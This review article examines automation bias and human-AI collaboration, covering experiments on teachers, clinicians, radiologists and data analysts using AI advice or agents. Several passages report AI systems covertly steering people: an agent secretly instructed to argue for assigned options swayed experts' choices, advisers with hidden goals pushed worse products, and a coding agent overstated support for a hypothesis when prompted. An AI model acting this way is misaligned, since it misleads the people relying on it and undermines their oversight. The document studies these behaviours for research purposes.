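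When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap with a colleague's proposal. The AI label therefore made teachers correct unfairly low marks less. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the gaps were 1.9 points with a colleague's proposal and 1.8 with an AI's, and the difference was not statistically significant. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, in either direction.

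Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect. But the teachers gave these ratings after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying that mark. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with their deferring to it because they thought it more competent.

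More strikingly, the teachers did badly under either label. They had the correct answers in front of them and still finished at least 1.4 points off on average, probably because many of them anchored on the 5. Changing the label from colleague to AI added only a few tenths of a point to the error. Other experiments also find that the source matters less than one might expect. Sánchez cites one in which identical wrong advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

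Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) reached a similar result for government decisions in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people received a prediction that other information in the case gave them reason to doubt. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when an equivalent one came from a human expert. Much of what researchers call automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice. If so, a hospital that adds a second radiologist to check the software should not show that radiologist the first one's opinion either.

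Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. In their second experiment, participants followed the advice more often when it matched stereotypes about ethnic groups. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

The third experiment, with civil servants, did not show selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families, many from ethnic minorities, for fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk scores. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Their explanation is reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test it, and the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other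 ways.

Selective adherence could do harm without changing the overall rate of overrides. For example, staff at a child welfare agency might accept high risk scores for poor families but look for reasons to overrule the same scores for wealthier ones. Each override might look like careful professional judgement, but the pattern would make the agency's decisions less fair than the scores alone. The agency would notice only if it compared overrides between groups.

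### Accepting advice that one distrusts

Distrust doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice either. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and nine doctors through a paid online panel. Each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were right and eleven were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was right.

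Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by an adjusted 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, yet they accepted half of them (374 of 748). They rejected 16% of right recommendations (112 of 680). The first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 on the fifth, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted it.

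Participants may have seen no better option. The nurses had to judge diagnoses, which is not usually their job, and nobody could examine the patient or ask for a test. Choudhury and colleagues also compare group averages, so the participants who distrusted a recommendation may not have been the ones who accepted it. Participants' decisions were still right in 66% of cases, well above the 48% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation.

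One of the two sets had a limit of 45 seconds per case. Participants accepted 50.5% of wrong recommendations in that set and 49.5% in the other. The sets contained different cases, so this is weak evidence about time pressure. The researchers also counted as rejections 50 decisions that participants failed to record in time. Without those, participants rejected 13% of the right recommendations and accepted 52% of the wrong ones.

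### When people reject right advice

In other studies, people mostly err by ignoring an AI that could have helped them. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions with advice from an AI. When the dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched to it in only 139 of 1,384 cases (a relative AI reliance of 10%). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (a relative self-reliance of 86%).

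As in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the high self-reliance mostly reflects people sticking with their first answer. These dermatologists also kept 90% of their wrong first answers. They gained 139 right answers and lost 82, and their accuracy rose by an average of only one percentage point. By another measure in the study, they relied very slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice. Having to answer first may also have made them use the AI less.

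Overconfidence is one likely reason people reject right advice. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people responded too little to the AI's predictions, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy. In separate work, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists also give AI predictions too little weight. The fact-checkers relied on the AI too little when it disagreed with them and tried less hard when it was confident. A deployer who pushes users to trust an AI more may therefore correct their under-reliance but reduce their effort further.

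People also reject advice because the system has been wrong before. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when it goes further than the errors justify. In Choudhury's study, participants who had trusted one recommendation less tended to trust the next one less too, although this may only show that some people give lower ratings throughout. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 94 radiographers and radiography students with an AI that had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. Participants' trust fell during the study. Losing trust in such an inaccurate AI is the correct response, and it becomes under-reliance only if people then also distrust a better system, or distrust the same system on the kinds of case it handles well.

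### Experience with the task and knowledge of AI

Experience seems to protect people against wrong advice, but it is unclear how much. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. They did just as well as the inexperienced ones when it was right, so their advantage didn't come from rejecting suggestions indiscriminately.

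*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows an even sharper contrast between experience levels. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the markings and 23% with them. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Unlike the mammography study, this study measured how readers performed without AI, but each percentage rests on 30 ratings, so one unusual reader could have changed it considerably.

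Experience may be a disadvantage when the AI is right. In Küper's study, dermatologists with more experience relied on the AI less, and most of the advice they disagreed with would have improved their answers. Seniority also can't protect people from AI errors outside their specialty, or from errors they have no way to detect from the case.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined how people's knowledge and experience of AI, as distinct from their knowledge of the task, relate to their use of its advice. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task,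 people's overconfidence and a description of the aid as highly competent also affected how they used the advice.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. If the pattern holds at work, a short introduction to AI could make some staff rely on it more. However, the participants were members of the public, and the study compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it can't show that teaching someone about AI would change their reliance in the same way.

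The evidence from professionals is patchy. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who rated their technological skills highly and little effect on the rest, but the uncertainty ranges overlap for some of the groups compared, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The doctors in Pakistan had more training than most hospitals give, but they still followed planted errors. Teaching users what an AI can't do seems sensible, but a deployer has little reason to treat completed training as proof that users will catch the AI's mistakes.

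### Why no single rate carries over to practice

These studies appear to disagree wildly about how often people follow wrong advice. Much of the disagreement comes from what they count.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong ratings | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion | 55% to 80%, depending on experience |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Wrong recommendations accepted | All wrong recommendations | 50% |
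| Küper and colleagues | Right first answers abandoned | Cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 14% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Right first answers reversed after a wrong prediction | All AI-aided answers, including those with a right prediction | 7% |

The same behaviour can produce very different rates of automation bias, depending on how it is counted. Suppose users make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is wrong in 100 of them. Alone, they would have been right in 80 of those 100 cases. With the AI, they switch to its wrong answer in 20 of the 80, and they agree with its error in the 20 cases they would have got wrong anyway. The rate of automation bias is 2% as Rosbach and colleagues count it (20 of 1,000), 25% as Küper and colleagues count it (20 of 80), and 40% as Choudhury and colleagues count it (40 of 100).

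The experiments also contain far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set and 52% of Choudhury and colleagues' cases, because researchers need enough errors to measure how people respond. These errors could bias the results in either direction. People who see an error every few minutes may become suspicious and catch a larger share than they would if they saw one a month. Researchers who write the errors themselves may also make them more convincing, or more blatant, than those of a real system.

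Difficulty matters too. The teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, but no one can reach a diagnosis that way. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues found that participants' trust differed less between right and wrong recommendations on the cases they considered difficult, where advice would be most useful.

The experiments also don't reproduce what users stand to gain or lose. The nurses and doctors won or lost ten points per case, with the same penalty for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting right advice. In the grading study, each completed survey earned a €0.50 donation to charity, whatever mark the teacher gave. In a hospital, a missed cancer does much more harm than a false alarm, and a doctor may have to justify overriding the AI, but not following it, to a senior colleague. Responsibility for a real patient might make doctors check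 more carefully, or it might lead them to follow the AI because that seems easier to defend.

A deployer cannot predict the number of bad decisions from even an accurate acceptance rate alone, because the number also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If an AI errs in 2% of cases and users accept 80% of its errors, they will accept 16 wrong recommendations in every 1,000. If it errs in half of all cases and users accept half of its errors, they will accept 250. The first group has a much higher rate of automation bias but accepts far fewer wrong recommendations. Its members would also see so few errors that they might never discover how many they let through.

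## What happens when an AI agent prepares the whole decision?

A bleed detector produces one output about one scan, and the radiologist can look at the same scan. An AI agent can do far more of the work. Suppose a city asks an analyst whether a job training programme is worth its cost. The analyst's agent might find the data, choose which participants to count, pick a statistical method, run the analysis and draft the recommendation. The analyst then approves a finished report, but each earlier step has already limited what it could conclude.

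Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. These decisions often have more than one reasonable answer.

If two methods are both defensible, advice to use one of them is neither right nor wrong, so an auditor can't place it in the four-case table or calculate over-reliance from it. But the choice of method can determine the outcome. If the training programme raises participants' wages but not their chances of having a job, an analyst can call it a success by measuring wages or a failure by measuring employment, without making an error in either case.

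Agents also make ordinary mistakes. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, had 20 professionals use the same agent for a data science test that a large US company gives job applicants. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test.

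Researchers can also design a task so that some answers are known to be worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had four options, one of which was designed to be the best. Advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, and most participants still called these advisers helpful. Anyone who knows the best option can detect this steering by comparing that option with what people chose, but this check isn't available when experts would disagree about which option is best.

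### A trial with randomly assigned preferences

*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) measured an agent's influence on such choices without needing a right answer. The 50 participants in the trial, run at Anthropic, were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a programme or treatment. According to a Chinese news report on the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all had passed a test on causal inference.

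Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it. The board set a threshold of a roughly 3 to 4% productivity gain but did not say how to measure productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions each participant had to make.

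| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | Farms by production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

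For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden instruction told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. The agent was not allowed to falsify data, and it had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants were not told about the instruction, and none guessed it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants took the agent's side 86% of the time. Without any influence, they would have matched the coin flip 50% of the time. A better measure of influence is how much more often people chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative:

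influence = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

This came to 72 percentage points. Assuming that nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it, the agent's preference decided 72% of the choices, and the other 28% would have been the same either way. Half of that 28% would match the coin flip by chance, which brings the total matching it to 86% (72 + 14).

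Some participants had taken a side before they learned the agent's preference. When the agent argued for the other option, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that the agent gave its preference first in 77% of decisions, so the 60% probably rests on a small share of the data.

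The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The trial was too small to rule out either no effect or a considerable one. But the recommendation also depended on the earlier choices, each of which could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A participant could therefore ignore the agent's advice on the recommendation and still reach the conclusion that its earlier advice had made likely.

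### Did participants follow the agent too readily?

The agent's preference changed most of the choices in the trial, but those choices were not necessarily bad. Both options were defensible, and an analyst with no preference between two sound methods loses nothing by accepting a suggestion. The agent also gave reasons, and people should change their minds when they hear a good one. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

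The coin flip limits how much credit persuasion deserves, since similar people ended up on opposite sides because they had heard opposite arguments. If they had compared the best case for each option, the order and source of the arguments should have mattered much less. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option, and in 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Those participants relied on the agent's argument instead of weighing the options themselves, which fits the definition of automation bias even though the advice was not wrong.

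Participants may still have behaved reasonably given what they knew. Someone who believes an adviser has compared the options has grounds to follow it, and participants had no reason to suspect that a coin flip had decided which side the agent argued for. 新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind calling the result classic subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because participants could read every argument the agent made and the coin flip was the only thing they didn't know about.

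Reports on the trial have also emphasized how participants described their work afterwards. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's. These data don't establish the claim in KIberblick's headline that experts follow the agent without noticing. People justifying a method normally give their reasons without saying where they first heard them. Participants also recalled most of their decisions accurately, and only a slim majority rated the recommendation as more their own.

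The people who receive the analysis face a more serious problem. A real board would take a signed recommendation as the analyst's own judgment, even though a different coin flip could have reversed it. The written reasons would not reveal this, and neither would the analyst's confidence, because participants who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest. A reviewer who looked for mistakes might find none. Turner proposes a stricter standard, under which analysts would sign an analysis only if they could explain why their choices fit the question and how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. The cooperative's board would need the second explanation most, because a single estimate of, say, 5% would not show that an equally defensible method gives 2%.

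### How far the result carries

The agent had instructions to argue for one side, so the 86% may overstate the influence of an ordinary agent that mentions both options or concedes more easily. But an ordinary agent may also pick a method without showing the user that there was a choice. The trial doesn't show which matters more.

The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience of data analysis. An agricultural economist would probably have firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

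Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could in principle have shaped the plan. That could hardly have produced a 72-point effect, but it is a reason for more caution about the weaker findings.

The agent also seems to have made the work better. Of the 61 people the researchers recruited, 11 chose to work without it. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent (about six of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it (about three of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it. The gap in flaws is too large to attribute to chance, but the researchers did not randomise the groups, so the people who declined the agent may have been less skilled or less used to such tasks.

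If even part of the benefit is real, banning the agent would protect analysts' independence, but many more of their analyses would fail for ordinary reasons. Ma and colleagues, however, found that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The two studies set different tasks, and Ma and colleagues compared people who all used an agent but chose how much to delegate, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

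### Several approvals can amount to one judgment

Participants in the trial had agents with different preferences, but in ordinary use, people who work with the same model probably get similar advice. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the task repeatedly with an agent that had no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations, so an agent that chose at random would pick any particular one about 3% of the time.

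This makes agreement between people who use the same model weaker evidence that a choice was clear. Suppose three analysts each choose between two defensible methods, and analysts working alone choose each method half the time. All three will agree 25% of the time by chance. If each has an agent that favours the first method, and each follows the agent's preference 86% of the time, all three will agree about 64% of the time (0.86³ + 0.14³). A manager might take three matching reports as a sign that the choice of method was clear, when they mostly reflect one model's preference. This calculation assumes that a model's ordinary preference sways analysts as much as the assigned preferences did in the trial. If it sways them less, they will agree less often, but still more often than analysts working alone.

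Adding a reviewer, a second team or a rival firm does not help much if they all consult the same model. In the radiology example, the person and the software tended to miss the same bleeds. Here, two people can share a preference because they both got it from the model, and neither has missed anything that a later check could find. Herdağdelen and colleagues are concerned that models' preferences will settle important questions in science and policy, including in research meant to keep AI safe.

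This could matter sooner in some fields than in others. In separate research, Anthropic found that 39% of economists used coding agents, compared with 25% of political scientists and 6% of public health researchers. Those who use agents don't all use the same product, and different models may have different preferences.

A second study gives some reason to doubt that agents make analyses uniform. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already answered with identical data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, with no human involvement. If agents always settled on one approach, the runs should have looked much alike.

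Codex's methods were about as varied as those of the human teams. Claude Code tried an average of 53 versions of the analysis per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones, and the most common result in all three groups was no clear effect of immigration.

The difference from the trial's simulations may come from what each study counted. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every statistical model that an agent ran, whereas the farm task required one choice per decision. An agent can test dozens of models and still report the same one in its conclusion every time. The agents also showed signs of shared habits. When several survey questions had to be combined into one scale, both agents' results differed from the human teams' results in the same direction, possibly because the agents tended to combine a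 more uniform set of questions. Codex also used one standard type of regression in 95% of its runs.

Alizadeh and colleagues found a larger problem in how the agents turned estimates into conclusions. When they instructed Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, while the estimates hardly changed. Under this instruction, Claude Code tended to leave out the decision rule that a careful analyst fixes in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. A milder prompt, which gave the agents an anti-immigration researcher's point of view, changed their choice of methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions.

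A reviewer who checked only the numbers in these reports would have approved conclusions that the numbers did not support. If a company put such an instruction into the standard prompt for all its analysts, their reports would agree for the same bad reason. The study covers only one dataset. The agents could also search the web, where the earlier teams' results are public, so their estimates may match the human ones partly because the agents drew on those results.

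### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager with the right to reject a proposal will often approve it if the subordinate who wrote it knows much more about the matter. In the farm trial, participants had formal authority over all five decisions, but the agent had most of the real authority over four.

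Software developers already divide the work in roughly this way. Anthropic found that people using Claude Code decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This is sensible for many programs, because the developer can test whether the result works. It is riskier in data analysis, where the choice of method can change the question. An analyst can measure yield per hectare to test whether the advice helps farms grow more, or yield per unit of cost to test whether it helps them farm more cheaply. An analyst who leaves that choice to the agent also lets it decide part of the question.

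Better records help only partly. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, says that people who delegate data analysis to an agent have to know its methods, the files it opened and whether its results are reproducible. An overseer can use that information to check what the agent did, but not to learn which other methods were defensible or what they would have shown, so a reproducible analysis can still depend on a choice that nobody examined.

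Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the current design of AI agents weakens the people who are supposed to oversee them. Parts of the farm trial fit this view. The agent usually spoke before the participant had taken a position, and it argued for one option. A person who works like this for years might also lose some of the skill needed to judge the agent's work. But the trial varied only which side the agent took, not how it was designed, so it can't show how much of the agent's influence comes from design and how much from people's ordinary readiness to take advice.

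### From approving each step to interrupting

Usage data suggest that experienced users of AI agents don't simply stop paying attention. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work the agent does on its own), compared with 5% for new users.

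Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. It argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving each step. This is plausible, since someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless actions may soon click without reading, and could be more useful watching for problems.

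But these figures can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. Across all users, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupted to inform or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns. They may have missed problems, or there may have been few to catch. People who reach 750 sessions may also have supervised differently from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that experience changed anyone's behaviour.

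Humans also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's public programming interface, 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not see whether its customers reviewed them later.

Judgment calls pose a more basic difficulty because users interrupt when they notice something wrong, such as a failed test or an agent working on the wrong file. If the agent decides to measure crop yield per hectare, users see no error that would prompt them to interrupt. The usage data therefore reasonably address the worry that users no longer catch an agent's mistakes, but they provide little evidence about whether users still make the choices that have no wrong answer.

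The agent's own pauses may be more useful here than the user's interruptions. Claude Code most often stopped by itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops), so the user at least learns that there is a decision to make. But participants in the farm trial saw the agent's arguments and still mostly took its side. A pause may therefore do little to improve the user's judgment unless the agent also makes the case for each option or asks for the user's view first, as Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest.

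## Do a person and an AI together decide better than either alone?

People who say that humans and AI "work better together" may mean that the pair decides better than the person would alone, which researchers call augmentation. Or they may mean that the pair decides better than either the person or the AI would alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy.

The two claims matter for different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to buy bleed-detection software needs to know whether its radiologists will find more bleeds with it. If the hospital already has the software and is deciding whether radiologists should still read every scan, it also needs to know how radiologists using the software compare with the software alone.

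Augmentation, in which a person decides better with an AI than without it, is much easier to achieve than a pair that outperforms both the person and the AI alone. If a person is right in 70% of cases, an AI in 90%, and the person with the AI in 80%, the AI has helped the person, but the pair makes twice as many errors as the AI alone. A study that only compared people with and without the AI would report a success and miss that the AI does better alone.

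### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that they could combine different kinds of scores. On average, the pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, a small effect.

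That benchmark is slightly harsh on the human–AI combination. Vaccaro and colleagues used either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever had the higher average in the experiment, and when the two were close, the higher score may have been partly due to luck. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average across them is a poor guide to how any particular system will perform.

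The type of task explained some of the variation. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the pairs scored 0.27 below the better of the two. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they scored 0.19 above it. The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation combines parts that need human insight with routine work that an AI does at least as well as a person. In most of the decision tasks, however, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers.

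It mattered even more who was better alone. When the person was better, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 below it. One group of researchers used the same screen design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, with these results:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
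| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people did little better than guessing, so they lost more accuracy by overriding right advice than they gained by correcting wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's answer. If so, complementarity will become harder as AI improves, because people will be the weaker partner in more tasks.

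### Results with newer models

The 2024 meta-analysis predates current models, and most of the systems in it were not generative AI. Its results may also have changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. AI agents search for papers, extract the results and update the analysis as new papers appear. By October 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human–AI pairs beat unaided people by 0.53 but fell 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone, so the earlier pattern also holds for generative AI.

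The 0.35 is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. It comes from only 171 results, because relatively few of the experiments measured how well the AI did alone. The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested are probably older than the ones people use now.

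In an exploratory analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, by both measures, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits their earlier explanation for the advantage of creation tasks. But researchers may have divided the work mainly in tasks that were easy to divide, so the comparison doesn't show that dividing the work would help in other tasks.

In an extreme example from medicine, doctors working with an AI did much worse than the AI alone. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access would have scored about 16 points higher if they had submitted its answers, assuming they could have got the same answers from it as the researchers did.

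Riedl and Weidmann (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, which analyses data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either did alone. Participants also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, which they couldn't have done by copying its usual answer.

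They then applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people without the AI. Whether such a pair beats its better member therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong during the test. This is one reason for Joint Activity Testing, a method covered later that deliberately varies the AI's performance.

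Conversation may help because people can question an answer and get the AI to correct it. But the two datasets also used different tasks and different AIs, so conversation may not be the reason their results differed. A model in a conversation also gets several attempts at a question, which could explain part of the gain on questions it had failed alone. Access to a chatbot isn't enough by itself, since the doctors who had GPT-4 gained almost nothing.

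Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone were not always those who did best with AI. They estimate that at least 38% of the variation in how well people worked with the AI was unrelated to how well they worked alone. If this holds outside multiple-choice tests, a hospital shouldn't assume that its best unaided radiologist will also do best with the software.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a more accurate AI

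Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the most detailed account of how experts combine an AI's prediction with their own judgement. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. In different parts of the experiment, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five senior radiologists.

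The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average performance. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, which helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their performance. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and a good combination of the two should have outperformed either alone.

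Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray, so they counted some of the evidence twice. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect.

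In an invented example, 20% of patients like the one being examined have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. A faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50%. The radiologist and the AI both detect the shadow, and each estimates 50%. If neither has found anything else, their combined estimate should still be 50%, because both relied on the same evidence.

A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%. One who gives it half that weight doubles the odds and arrives at 67%. By the researchers' definition, the second radiologist has paid too little attention to the AI, but has still been misled by it.

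Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that automation neglect alone would leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it. The advice can be harmful only if radiologists double count. Training them to trust the AI more would correct automation neglect but could make double counting worse. In the example, it would move the estimate from 67% to 80%, further from the truth.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the information properly, it would be best to give most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. A later section discusses this arrangement. The AI in their experiment dates from 2019, however, and a newer one might be unsure less often.

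### When the AI is rarely wrong

The better an AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. People do better with the AI than without it, but they don't reach the AI's own level. In a 2025 paper in an IEEE engineering journal, Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey addressed why highly reliable decision support often leads to suboptimal performance. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers that cites their paper, explains the problem using the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means making something worse by trying to improve it.

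As explained earlier, a user who rejects yes-or-no advice more than twice as often as it is wrong cannot beat the AI. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the limit is 4%, so someone who overrides 5% of its recommendations will do worse than the AI even if they catch all its errors. Someone who overrides the AI that rarely probably doesn't feel they are meddling. A user who never overrides the AI will only match its accuracy.

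To do better, the user needs some indication of which recommendations are wrong, and In-Mind notes that current systems usually give very little. The article adds three psychological reasons why people override the AI too often. They are responsible for the outcome and feel they should contribute something, so approving everything seems wrong. They underestimate the AI's accuracy, even after seeing the figures. They also trust human judgement more than a machine's.

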